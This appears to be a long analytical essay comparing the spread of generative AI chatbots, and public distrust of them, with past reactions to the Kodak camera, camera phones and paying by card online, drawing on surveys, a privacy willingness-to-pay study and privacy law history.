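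The results hold up fairly well against other surveys. When the economists asked the same questions in a different online panel, 41 percent used generative AI, compared with 40 percent in their own panel. Pew's random sample is a tougher check. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 57.9 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Pew's 49 percent includes people aged 65 and over, of whom only 23 percent use chatbots. If they make up a little under a quarter of adults, Pew's figure for adults under 65 is about 57 percent.

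By the second quarter, the share in the economists' series had reached 61.8 percent. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that in polls by Edison Research, the share of adults using an AI platform weekly rose from 52 percent in February to 65 percent in May. Samples of about 1,000 people would rarely differ by that much through chance alone. But the increase is more than three times what Bick and colleagues measured over roughly the same months, so the poll probably overstates the growth.

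To compare speeds, the economists counted from each technology's first mass-market product. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. For the PC they chose 1981, when IBM released its first model. For the internet they chose 1995, when the US government's National Science Foundation closed its own network and opened the way to commercial traffic. For generative AI they chose 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

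Counted this way, about 40 percent of working-age adults used generative AI after two years, compared with about 20 percent for the internet after two years and about 20 percent for the PC after three. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a shorter account of the research, the internet took about five years to reach the same level of use as AI, and the PC about twelve.

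AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from outside work. After two years, 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25 percent who used a computer at work three years after the IBM PC came out. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC.

The economists later raised their overall estimate for late 2024 to 45 percent. In an October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they wrote that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, and in the version published in *Management Science* they wrote that it had spread faster. Both versions put the share of workers who had used AI in the previous week at 27 percent.

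### How much the starting year matters

Other starting years are defensible. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units, but they acknowledge that the Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80 were all on sale by 1977. Epoch AI considers a similar objection to starting in 2022, that AI's spread could be counted from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT.

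To show how the choice of start date affects the workplace comparison, the table divides the share of workers who used computers in 1984 (25 percent) and the share who used AI in 2024 (27 percent) by the number of years since each possible start date.

| Start of the PC | Start of generative AI | PC, points gained per year | AI, points gained per year | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2022 | 25 ÷ 3 = 8.3 | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | AI |
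| 1977 | 2022 | 25 ÷ 7 = 3.6 | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | AI |
| 1981 | 2020 | 25 ÷ 3 = 8.3 | 27 ÷ 4 = 6.8 | PC |
| 1977 | 2020 | 25 ÷ 7 = 3.6 | 27 ÷ 4 = 6.8 | AI |

AI adoption has been faster on average than PC adoption when both are measured from comparable products. The Apple II (1977) and GPT-3 (2020) were early products that mostly reached enthusiasts and developers, while the IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) reached a much wider public. The PC is ahead only if it is measured from 1981 and AI from 2020, which is hard to justify. These averages are crude because adoption follows an S-curve, not a straight line.

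Generative AI's lead over the internet is less certain. Bick and colleagues compared AI use among people aged 18 to 64 with international figures for internet use that count people of all ages, including children. *Internet users for the United States*, on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site, gives World Bank figures of this kind. Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007) gives the share of adults who went online, which was considerably higher. The table shows both alongside Pew's figures for chatbots and Bick and colleagues' figures for generative AI.

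| Years since start | Internet, all ages | Internet, adults | Chatbots, adults | Generative AI, ages 18–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% (1997) | 36% (1997) | 33% (2024) | 46% (late 2024) |
| 3 | 30% (1998) | 41% (1998) | 49% (early 2026) | 56% (late 2025) |

Pew's surveys make the fairer comparison because they cover adults of every age in both periods. By that measure, the internet was slightly ahead of chatbots after two years and behind after three. Counting from GPT-3 would put the internet clearly ahead, since 41 percent of adults were online after three years and only 33 percent had tried a chatbot after four. But the internet had a head start, because 9 percent of Americans were already using it in 1995. AI has therefore spread faster than the PC under any reasonable choice of dates, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the dates and the survey.

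### Why a free service spreads faster than hardware

Bick and colleagues think low cost is one likely reason AI has spread so quickly. A family that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and one that wanted the internet in the 1990s also had to pay for a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version that people can try in a few minutes on a phone most of them already own, and they lose almost nothing if they dislike it. Trying hybrid corn was a more serious decision, because a farmer had to plant some of his land with it and wait for the harvest.

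Cost also helps explain why AI's lead over the PC was so much bigger at home than at work. In 1984 employers paid for office computers, so workers could use them for free. Employees have often used generative AI at work before their employers formally adopted it. A Census Bureau survey found that 5.4 percent of firms had adopted it by February 2024, far below the share of workers who said they used it that year.

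The share of employed adults who use generative AI at work rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), calls adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it.

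Epoch AI fitted trend lines to data on how quickly American households have adopted technologies since electricity. The time a technology needed to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. If ChatGPT had followed the trend, it would have needed about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that weekly use reached 10 percent in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later. These estimates are rough because Epoch AI calculated them by multiplying ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers by the American share of visits to its website.

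The historical data count households, while the ChatGPT estimate counts individuals. This probably makes ChatGPT's adoption look slower by comparison, because a household with one telephone counted as an adopter even if it had five members. The trend lines also include only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of households, the same selection problem that affects the privacy panic cycle. Leaving out slower and failed products makes the historical pace look faster, which biases the comparison further against ChatGPT. It is still a guess that chatbots will reach 70 percent of households.

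Epoch AI attributes shortening adoption times partly to better infrastructure, such as computer networks. Chatbots needed no new wires or devices, so ChatGPT's fast adoption is partly a result of the smartphone's success. Chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how fast people will buy AI devices that cost hundreds of dollars. Only about 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users, or 4 percent, paid for it in April 2025, down from about 5.5 percent in January 2024.

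### Why half of American adults stay away

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked the 51 percent of adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
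| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Two of these reasons reflect distrust, one of whoever holds the data and the other of the product itself. About 28 percent of all adults avoid chatbots and cite the use of their personal information as a major reason, and about 23 percent avoid them and cite accuracy as one. These groups overlap because respondents could choose more than one reason.

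It is harder to tell how many of these people would use a chatbot if they trusted it. People with no interest in chatbots may also say they distrust them, so some of the reported distrust may never have affected a decision. In the study by Zou described below, more than 80 percent of AI users also said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. If most users share this concern, it can't fully explain why others stay away. Users may find chatbots useful enough to use them anyway.

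Sixty-seven percent of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot within a year, including 40 percent who said they were not at all likely to, while 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. Such answers are not a reliable forecast. In 1998, 57 percent of Americans who were not online told Pew that they did not worry at all about missing out, and another 22 percent worried "not very much", but most of the country was online within a few years. A defender of the smartphone analogy can reasonably expect chatbot use to spread in the same way, although Pew's 1998 question was about missing out and not about trust.

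Seventy-seven percent of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34 percent of those under 30.

### Whether users trust the chatbots they use

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month. Zou works at Profound, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers. The respondents were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Zou weighted the sample to match the age and education of AI users rather than all adults, which is the right target for a study of users.

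Only 35 to 37 percent of each major chatbot's users said they trust AI in general. This is good evidence that people will use a product without trusting the technology behind it, at least when the product is cheap and easy to stop using.

Zou then asked people which companies' chatbots they trusted more. Among respondents who ranked both products in a pair, 59 percent put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, 66 percent put Claude above Gemini, and 60 percent put ChatGPT above Gemini. These rankings are relative, so a person who distrusts every AI company still has to put one first.

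The gap between users and non-users was wider. Non-users here are people who use some AI assistant and have heard of the one in question but don't use it. Seventy-six percent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted chatbots, compared with 41 percent of non-users, a gap of 35 points. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, partly because 54 percent of non-users ranked it in their top three.

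Zou describes trust in Claude as earned through use, but the same figures would appear if people simply tried the chatbots they already trusted. About 43 percent of respondents who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Out of 100 people who know of it, about 33 of the 43 users and 23 of the 57 non-users rank it in their top three. If nobody's opinion ever changed, then 59 percent of the people who trusted Claude from the start (33 of 56) went on to use it, compared with 23 percent of those who did not (10 of 44). Even if use had no effect on trust, the entire gap would appear if trusting people were about two and a half times as likely to try Claude.

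That ratio is quite plausible for a product that competes with better-known free ones. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot show which explanation is right. The flat trust in Quinnipiac's polls does not settle the question either. New users may be more sceptical than early ones, which would hide some growth in trust among longer-term users.

### Concern without action

More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents were concerned about their conversation data, but about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's maker trains its models on their conversations. Only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. This extends to AI assistants the privacy paradox, in which people worry about privacy but do little to protect it. Zou also looked for differences between the people who act on their concern and those who don't.

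Zou counted how many of five protective measures each respondent had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using the service while signed out, and paying for a more private plan. In a regression that held respondents' other attitudes and circumstances fixed, those who knew the company's training policy had used an average of 0.34 more measures, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. Zou concludes that the paradox comes from a lack of information, not indifference.

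That conclusion is stronger than the figures allow. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of concern, a difference of four points, is associated with 0.67 more measures, twice the effect of knowing the policy. However, few people are at the bottom of the scale, so differences in concern can't explain much of the difference in behaviour. Taking measures may also lead people to learn about the policy, since someone who opens the settings to delete their history may find out about training there. All the factors together explain only 18 percent of the variation between people. Still, ignorance is clearly common, which undermines the idea that people who keep using a chatbot have weighed the risks and accepted them.

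### What users would pay for privacy

Zou also ran an experiment to estimate willingness to pay, the price change that would offset a feature. Each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary chatbot plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou varied the price and the three features independently, which makes it possible to estimate each one's effect on people's choices.

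The statistical model, called a conditional logit, treats the appeal of a plan as a sum:

appeal = (a × human review) + (b × training) + (c × sponsored answers) + (d × price) + everything else

Each feature is 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients a, b, c and d measure how strongly each thing affects appeal, and all four are negative because people dislike human review, training, advertising and higher prices. The model treats "everything else" as random. The probability that someone picks a plan is e raised to the power of its appeal, without the random part, divided by the sum of that quantity for both plans. Zou estimated the coefficients that best fit people's choices, excluding cases where they picked neither plan.

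If two plans are identical except that one has human review and costs w dollars a month less, the discount raises that plan's appeal by −d × w and the review lowers it by −a. People are equally likely to choose either plan when these effects cancel out, which happens when w = a ÷ d. The willingness to pay is therefore the feature's coefficient divided by the price coefficient.

Zou publishes the dollar values and the effects on people's choices but not the coefficients. Coefficients of about −0.47 for human review, −0.125 for training and −0.042 for each dollar of price would fit both. Dividing the first two by the price coefficient gives $11.19 to avoid human review and $2.98 to avoid training, each within a cent of the published $11.20 and $2.97. With these coefficients, about 62 percent of people would choose the plan without human review if both plans cost the same, and half would if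 the plan with human review cost $11.20 less.

People valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 percent, followed by human review at 29 percent.

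The dollar amounts are less certain than the ranking of the features. People spending imaginary money may give too little weight to price. That would make the price coefficient too small and every willingness to pay too large. The ranking would stay the same, because each feature's coefficient is divided by the same price coefficient. Few users have ever paid for better privacy, which is another reason to doubt that many would spend $11 a month on it. But the sample left out people who avoid chatbots altogether because of privacy, and they might value it more than anyone surveyed, so the estimate for privacy could also be too low.

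Zou points out that public debate and regulators concentrate on training, which users cared about least of the three. They objected much more to a person reading their words, and owners of smart speakers raised the same objection when they learned that workers listened to their recordings. One explanation, from the theory of contextual integrity, is that someone confiding in a chatbot does not expect a stranger at the company to read the conversation. People may also care less about training because they have little idea what a company can do with a conversation once its model has learned from it.

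## Hand-held cameras and camera phones

The smartphone analogy rests on two kinds of camera, the Kodak of 1888 and the camera phones that spread after 2000. Both upset bystanders more than buyers, and cameras, unlike chatbots, have many bystanders. The comparison between the two cameras is older than the argument about AI. In July 2004, Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* called the reaction to the Kodak "eerily familiar".

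### The Kodak

Before the Kodak, people had to hold still for half a minute or more to be photographed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Invention of the “Snapshot” Changed the Way We Viewed the World*. The law professor Ryan Calo told the magazine that a studio sitter had to consent and also to "cooperate a lot". George Eastman's Kodak was a small box that cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. When the film ran out, the owner posted the whole camera to Eastman's factory in Rochester, New York, where workers developed the pictures and reloaded it. The Kodak could catch people in motion, so its owner could photograph passers-by without their consent or cooperation.

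Newspapers soon called people who took pictures without asking "Kodak fiends". The Hartford Courant warned sedate citizens that their Sunday school pupils might see a photograph of them in high spirits. In July 1891 the founder of Asbury Park, an American seaside resort, banned Kodaks on the beach and ordered the police to arrest anyone caught taking a snapshot. *No Kodaks There*, in the American Journal of Photography, reported that many young women had stopped bathing for fear that photographs of their legs would end up in somebody's album.

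Some people confronted photographers directly. In Britain, young men reportedly formed a "Vigilance Association" to beat men who photographed women coming out of the sea. The American heir Reginald Vanderbilt horsewhipped a man he accused of taking his picture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. President Theodore Roosevelt told a boy who tried to photograph him, "You ought to be ashamed of yourself", according to the privacy panic cycle report, as quoted by the business blog Empoprise-BI (2015).

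Much of this was comic writing, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it. The best-known passage about the Kodak fiend, which the photography site Luminous-Lint reproduces, ends by advising readers to "keep cool, stand erect, and wear a kindly face". The newspapers show that being photographed without knowing it was a familiar complaint, but nobody polled Americans about the Kodak, so we don't know how many people shared it.

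At least one ban on Kodaks, at the Washington Monument, was short-lived. George Eastman Museum's *Newspaper article regarding S. A. Grant, Acting Secretary of War* describes an 1891 clipping in which the War Department permits their use there. Objections to the cameras continued after the ban ended, as when Roosevelt scolded the boy in 1901.

Meanwhile, cameras were selling well. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* cites a photography journal's estimate that amateurs had more than 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898. Eastman introduced the one-dollar Brownie in 1900. Smithsonian magazine writes that a third of American households had a camera by 1905, but this is hard to reconcile with its statement that Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million by then. The country had about 16 million households in 1900, so 1.2 million cameras could have reached at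 most one in thirteen. Other makers would have had to sell more than three times as many as Eastman to make up the difference. Most people who appeared in a stranger's snapshot in the 1890s probably had no camera of their own.

### Warren, Brandeis and the law of portraits

In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890) argued that the law had not kept up with the camera. They noted that libel law protected a person's reputation but gave no claim for hurt feelings alone. Contract law protected people who sat for a portrait. In an English case of 1888, a court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling copies of a customer's picture because this broke an implied term of their agreement. When a judge in that case asked what would happen if someone took the picture "on the sly", the customer's lawyer conceded that there would be no trust or contract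 to enforce.

The new cameras made it easy to photograph people secretly, so Warren and Brandeis wanted a right that would hold against strangers. They found a basis for it in older cases where courts had stopped people from publishing private letters, or even a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Judges had usually said these rulings protected property. Warren and Brandeis replied that a letter with no market value gets the same protection as a valuable one, so property cannot be the real reason. They named the principle "inviolate personality" and argued that it protects a person's image as well as their private writing.

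The right Warren and Brandeis proposed did not stop the publication of matters of public interest, and it ended once the person consented or published the facts. A publisher could not avoid liability by showing that the material was true or that he meant no harm. The victim could sue for damages and, in a few cases, get an injunction. Warren and Brandeis also wanted criminal penalties, which only legislators could create. But they were mainly concerned with newspapers and gossip, and their right would probably have done little about a young man who kept his beach snapshots in an album.

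The courts were slow to adopt the idea. Abigail Roberson, a teenager in New York State, discovered that a flour company had put her face on advertisements (25,000 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine). In 1902 the state's highest court rejected her claim, four to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker called Warren and Brandeis's work "a clever article" but found no such right in the law. Newspapers were indignant, and the next year the state legislature banned the use of a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. That statute remains in force, and New York's courts still recognise no broader right of privacy, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

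The Supreme Court of Georgia went further in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). An insurer had used Paolo Pavesich's picture to represent a healthy policyholder, although he had never bought a policy. The court recognised a right of privacy and warned that people would otherwise take revenge themselves, as Vanderbilt had with his horsewhip. By 1960 courts in 26 states and the District of Columbia had accepted some form of the right. Warren and Brandeis had proposed a single right, and the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the later cases into four kinds of tort, or civil wrong, in 1960, though Smithsonian magazine credits Warren and Brandeis with four new torts.

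Smithsonian magazine traces these laws to the Kodak, which is only partly right, because some of the cases behind them involved professional photographers. Pavesich sued a photographer along with the insurer. Elizabeth Peck, a widow who did not drink, sat for a portrait in an Iowa studio in 1904, and the photographer sold the negatives to a whiskey company that put her in its advertisements. The law that grew out of such cases deals with the sale of portraits, which in terms of contextual integrity means pictures that went to the wrong recipient. It does not stop a stranger from taking photographs in the street.

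While running for president, Judge Parker complained that he could not put his hands in his pockets without fear of being photographed. Roberson replied publicly that, as he should know, he had no right to be left alone. People photographed in public in the United States still broadly have no such right.

### Camera phones

The Japanese carrier J-Phone released one of the first phones with a built-in camera in 2000. By 2006, roughly half of all phones sold worldwide had one. Camera phones spread far faster than the Kodak had, but this is weak evidence of what buyers thought of the camera, because they needed a phone and the camera came with it.

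Gyms, schools and some employers banned camera phones. Samsung, which made them, restricted their use in some of its own plants in 2003 for fear of industrial spying. In Japan, phone companies agreed among themselves that the camera should make a shutter sound even when the phone is on silent. South Korea's industry adopted a standard for the sound in 2004. The sound was meant to warn people that they were being photographed.

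In the United States, Congress made covert intimate pictures a federal crime. The House Judiciary Committee's *Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2003* (2004), its report on the bill, blamed small hidden cameras, cell phone cameras and the speed at which pictures travel on the internet. The law punishes anyone who intentionally captures an image of another person's "private area", naked or in underwear, without consent and where that person reasonably expects privacy. It defines that expectation in two ways:

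- The person is somewhere that a reasonable person would feel able to undress without being photographed.
- A reasonable person would believe that the private area is not visible to the public, whether the place itself is public or private.

The second definition covers a phone held under a skirt on the stairs of a federal building. Many state laws at the time protected people in changing rooms and bathrooms but did little for people in public places.

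The U.S. Congress' *Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) became law that December. It applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as national parks and federal buildings, and the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. The committee hoped that states would copy it. The Congressional Budget Office expected relatively few offenders, and Associated Press' *Camera-phone crackdown* (2004) reported that such cases would probably not be a high priority for the FBI.

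Phones were only part of the problem. The committee's main example was Susan Wilson of Monroe, Louisiana, whose neighbour hid camera equipment in her attic and watched her family for months. Louisiana had no law against it at the time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, described cameras fixed to shoes and hats, according to InternetNews' *Lawmakers OK Video Voyeurism Privacy Bill*. The Act applies to any camera and does not mention phones.

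Legislators have continued to find gaps in the law. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state's voyeurism law did not cover a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on Boston's trolleys, because the women were dressed and in public. The legislature changed the law within days. England and Wales made the same conduct a specific offence in 2019. In South Korea the shutter sound did not end covert filming, because offenders can use a hidden camera or a silent app. Tens of thousands of women marched in Seoul in 2018 to protest against covert filming.

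### What people got used to

The complaints about cameras had quite different histories:

| Complaint | What happened to it | Position in the United States now |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers photograph people in public | Faded, though some people complained for years | Generally legal |
| Companies use people's portraits to sell things | Grew as advertisers took up photography, until courts and legislatures acted | Generally illegal without consent |
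| People take or make intimate pictures without consent | Never faded | A crime on federal property and under many state laws |

Unease about being photographed in public is the best evidence for the smartphone analogy. Law cannot explain why that unease faded, because the War Department let Kodaks into the Washington Monument twelve years before New York passed its statute, and the statute did not restrict snapshots.

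Familiarity probably explains much of the change in attitudes toward cameras. People soon found cameras fun, and Smithsonian magazine describes a game called "snapshooting", in which players ran from someone chasing them with a camera. Brides began to plan weddings with the pictures in mind. Bare legs on a beach also stopped being scandalous, so a snapshot of them revealed less, but that had little to do with getting used to cameras. Some people may also have given up objecting, as Roberson's reply to Parker would have advised. Without surveys from the time, nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

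Etiquette and visibility probably helped too. Someone who raises a phone and aims it gives the people in front of it a chance to turn away or object, and friends can tell the photographer to stop. Nearly all the conduct that remained unacceptable denies people that chance by hiding the camera, whether in an attic, in a shoe or under a skirt. So people seem to have accepted photography they can see, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have accepted hidden cameras. This is why makers of camera glasses have fitted recording lights.

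The Kodak supports the analogy in one respect. Its first owners sent every picture to Eastman's factory, where workers handled them all, much as a picture taken with an AI device may go to the maker's servers. The complaints from the period that historians quote are about the person holding the camera, not the factory. But Eastman's workers could not search a million prints for one face. The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) points out that organisations once threw data away to save money, whereas cheap storage often makes it easier to keep everything and find uses for it later. The council, which advised the US government, lists camera phones among the devices adding to this growth in stored data. It leaves open whether modern computing repeats the old pattern or differs from it.

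### Testing the privacy panic cycle

The privacy panic cycle, the thesis that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades with use, fits the first row of the table fairly well but the other two badly. Some of the feared harms happened, although ITIF writes that dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize". In the Kodak's first year, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that put women's heads on other women's naked bodies. Advertisers used people's portraits without permission, and voyeurs used small cameras. These harms became easier to commit as more people owned cameras.

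Defenders of the cycle can fairly reply that lawmakers in both periods did roughly what ITIF recommends. In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?*, Castro says that policymakers should step in when harm is clear and should not legislate against hypothetical harms. New York acted after Roberson's case, and Congress acted after voyeurs had been caught. Both laws punish certain uses of a picture or a camera without restricting the device. The Asbury Park ban, which did restrict the device, now looks silly. If Congress had banned cameras in phones in 2004, it would have prevented a great deal of harmless photography without stopping Susan Wilson's neighbour.

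Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, would go further and leave even most valid concerns to learning, experiment and coping, preferring education to regulation where something must be done. This is close to the newspaper's advice to keep cool, and it worked reasonably well for snapshots in the street. It would not have helped Roberson, because coping would have done little about the 25,000 advertisements that used her picture.

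Waiting for clear harm also leaves the first victims without legal protection. Roberson lost her case, and the law that followed came too late to help her. Louisiana had no law against video voyeurism that Wilson's neighbour could have broken. Warren and Brandeis's early warning gave judges a worked-out theory when the cases arrived, even though New York's court rejected it. Castro might accept this much, since he says that privacy advocates have an important role in identifying harm, but he wants them to concentrate on harm that has already happened.

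The alarm does not seem to have slowed the adoption of either kind of camera much. Amateurs had over a million roll-film cameras within ten years of the first "Kodak fiend" stories, and phone makers kept adding cameras while gyms put up signs against them. ITIF argues, however, that unwarranted fear slows the adoption of useful products, and blames it for delays to smart electricity meters and electronic identification.

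## Paying by card on the internet

In the late 1990s many internet users would not type a credit card number into a website, which slowed the growth of online shopping. Card companies and online marketplaces responded by taking on much of the buyer's risk. By 2007 about half of American adults had bought something online, although three in four internet users still disliked giving their card number or personal information online.

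### Who stayed away, and why

*Building Consumer Trust Online* (Hoffman, Novak and Peralta, 1999) drew on two surveys from 1997. The first was a representative sample of 1,555 American web users. It represented about 45 million people, of whom only 4.5 million, or 10 percent, had ever bought anything on the web. The second had 14,014 respondents, but they were volunteers who filled in a form on a website and tended to be experienced users, so it is a poor guide to how common an opinion was.

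Hoffman and her colleagues distinguished the fear that someone would steal a card number from the fear that a website would pass on personal information. Almost 95 percent of the volunteers had at some time refused to give a website personal information, and more than 80 percent did not want sites to resell it. Between 67 and 75 percent had no interest in trading their data for money or access, but over 72 percent would have given demographic details if sites had explained how they would use this information.

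A 1999 survey of 4,523 online consumers by the research firm NFO Interactive likewise found that privacy was the main worry. Of the reluctant shoppers, 69.4 percent said a major reason was fear that shops would not keep their information private, according to Internet News' *Consumers to E-Tailers* (1999).

Like the reasons people give for avoiding chatbots, such answers may overstate the effect of fear. In a 1998 web survey, GVU, a research centre at Georgia Tech, asked whether giving card details was the single most important reason for not buying more often. Of roughly 1,140 respondents, 36 percent strongly disagreed and 19 percent somewhat disagreed, so something else mattered more to over half.

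The best estimate of the sales lost to fear comes from *Online Shopping* (Horrigan, 2008), a study for the Pew Internet & American Life Project. Interviewers telephoned 2,400 adults in August and September 2007, of whom 1,684 used the internet. Sixty-six percent of these users had bought a product online. Horrigan used a logistic regression to estimate each user's probability of having done so from their attitudes, income, age, education, internet connection and other factors. With everything else held fixed, the model predicted that 73 percent of internet users would have bought online if the 75 percent who disliked giving card or personal details had felt comfortable about it.

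The 7-point difference is about a fifth of the people who had not yet bought. It was the largest effect of any attitude Horrigan tested, though giving everyone a broadband connection would have added nearly as much, 6 points. The estimate could be too high, because buying may have made people more comfortable, and the same problem arises with trust in chatbots. It could also understate lost sales, because someone who bought one book in 1999 and never risked buying online again counts as a buyer.

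Fear was strongest among poorer users. In households with incomes below $25,000, 44 percent of internet users strongly disliked giving out their details and 58 percent had bought something online. In households above $100,000, the figures were 25 and 83 percent. In a Pew Research Center announcement, Horrigan pointed out that people short of money and time could gain a lot from online bargains. They also had more to lose, because a wrong charge that a richer household would hardly notice could make them miss a rent payment.

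### Concern fell, but stayed high

Concern eased in the early years. The research firm Forrester found that the share of online households who felt safe using a credit card on the internet rose from 15 percent in early 1998 to 53 percent in July 1999, according to E-Commerce Times' *Online Credit Card Security Fears Waning, But Still a Factor*. The share who thought the internet was not a secure place to use a card fell from 71 to 40 percent. Forrester also found that people grew more comfortable the longer they had been online.

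Hoffman and her colleagues had found instead that worries about security and privacy increased with online skill. But they studied only people who had never bought online and never planned to. Experienced users who got over their worries had become buyers and were no longer in that group, so those who remained were likely to be the ones who distrusted online shopping. Forrester's result is the better guide to online households in general.

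Horrigan's figures show how buying grew after that:

| | June 2000 | September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use the internet | 48% | 74% |
| Internet users who have bought a product online | 46% | 66% |
| All adults who have bought a product online | 22% | 49% |

If internet users had been no more likely to buy online in 2007 than in 2000, 34 percent of adults would have bought something (46 percent of the 74 percent who were online). More than half of the 27-point rise therefore came from internet users becoming more likely to buy. Yet in the same 2007 survey, 75 percent of users disliked giving out their details, 36 percent of them strongly. Since 66 percent had bought something, at least 41 percent must have done so despite this dislike.

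Forrester asked whether people felt safe and Pew asked what they disliked, so their results do not form a single trend. A person can think a purchase is safe enough and still dislike making it.

### What reduced the buyer's risk

A thief can get a card number while it travels to the shop or after the shop has stored it. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, introduced SSL, a system that encrypts the number on its way to the shop. When a browser connects, the shop's server sends a certificate containing a public key, and the browser checks that an authority it recognises has signed the certificate. The browser then picks a random secret and encrypts it with the public key. Only the server has the private key that decrypts it, so the two now share a secret that an eavesdropper cannot read, and they use it to encrypt the order. SSL does not protect against a dishonest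 shop or a thief who breaks into the shop's records.

The law already limited how much a cardholder could lose to such a thief. Under a provision Congress passed in 1970, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, and the bank that issued the card has to prove its case if it sues for the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that publishes the detailed rules, says in its comments on *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* that the cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods over the internet using only the card number.

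American Express began guaranteeing its customers against online fraud in 1998, and Visa and MasterCard dropped the $50 charge in 2000, according to CNNfn's *Worry-free Web shopping* (2000). The companies said they wanted to improve service, but CNNfn thought they also wanted people to shop more on the internet. Most of the policies excluded careless cardholders. Visa's *Zero Liability Policy* still has exceptions, including some commercial and anonymous prepaid cards, but it covers fraud on both credit and debit cards.

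Card numbers can be stolen, and a shop can also take the money and send nothing. If a credit cardholder cannot settle a dispute with a shop, the CFPB's rules allow them to withhold payment and raise the complaint against the card issuer. The purchase must generally have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an internet purchase took place, so this right is less certain online than in a local shop. Goods that never arrive may also count as a billing error, which has a separate procedure. The issuer must not report the amount as overdue until the dispute is over.

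A business still has to pay for the fraud. A trade body for credit unions, which issue cards, complains in *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* that its members bear the loss. Issuers can often pass it back to the shop by reversing the payment, known as a chargeback. Whichever business bears the loss can act against fraud, for example by refusing suspicious orders.

### Seller ratings on eBay

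Buyers on the auction site eBay usually paid a stranger before receiving the goods, and ratings partly took the place of a shop's reputation. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1. eBay showed the seller's net score beside every item, so a seller who cheated would damage a score that had taken years to build.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested what a good score was worth. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000. For each of 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, he sold one lot, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no ratings. He gave all buyers the same service.

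In the 198 usable pairs, Swanson's established identity sold 63 percent of its lots and his new identities sold 56 percent. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 percent more to the established identity, or $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 percent less to 19 percent more. Some of the premium may also have come from Swanson's old customers, who accounted for 24 percent of bidder entries on the established identity's lots and 11 percent on the new identities' lots.

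The researchers then bought some of the new sellers' postcards and left one or two complaints. In another 35 pairs, the complaints made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. The researchers suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the comments and looked only at the net score, which a single complaint hardly changes.

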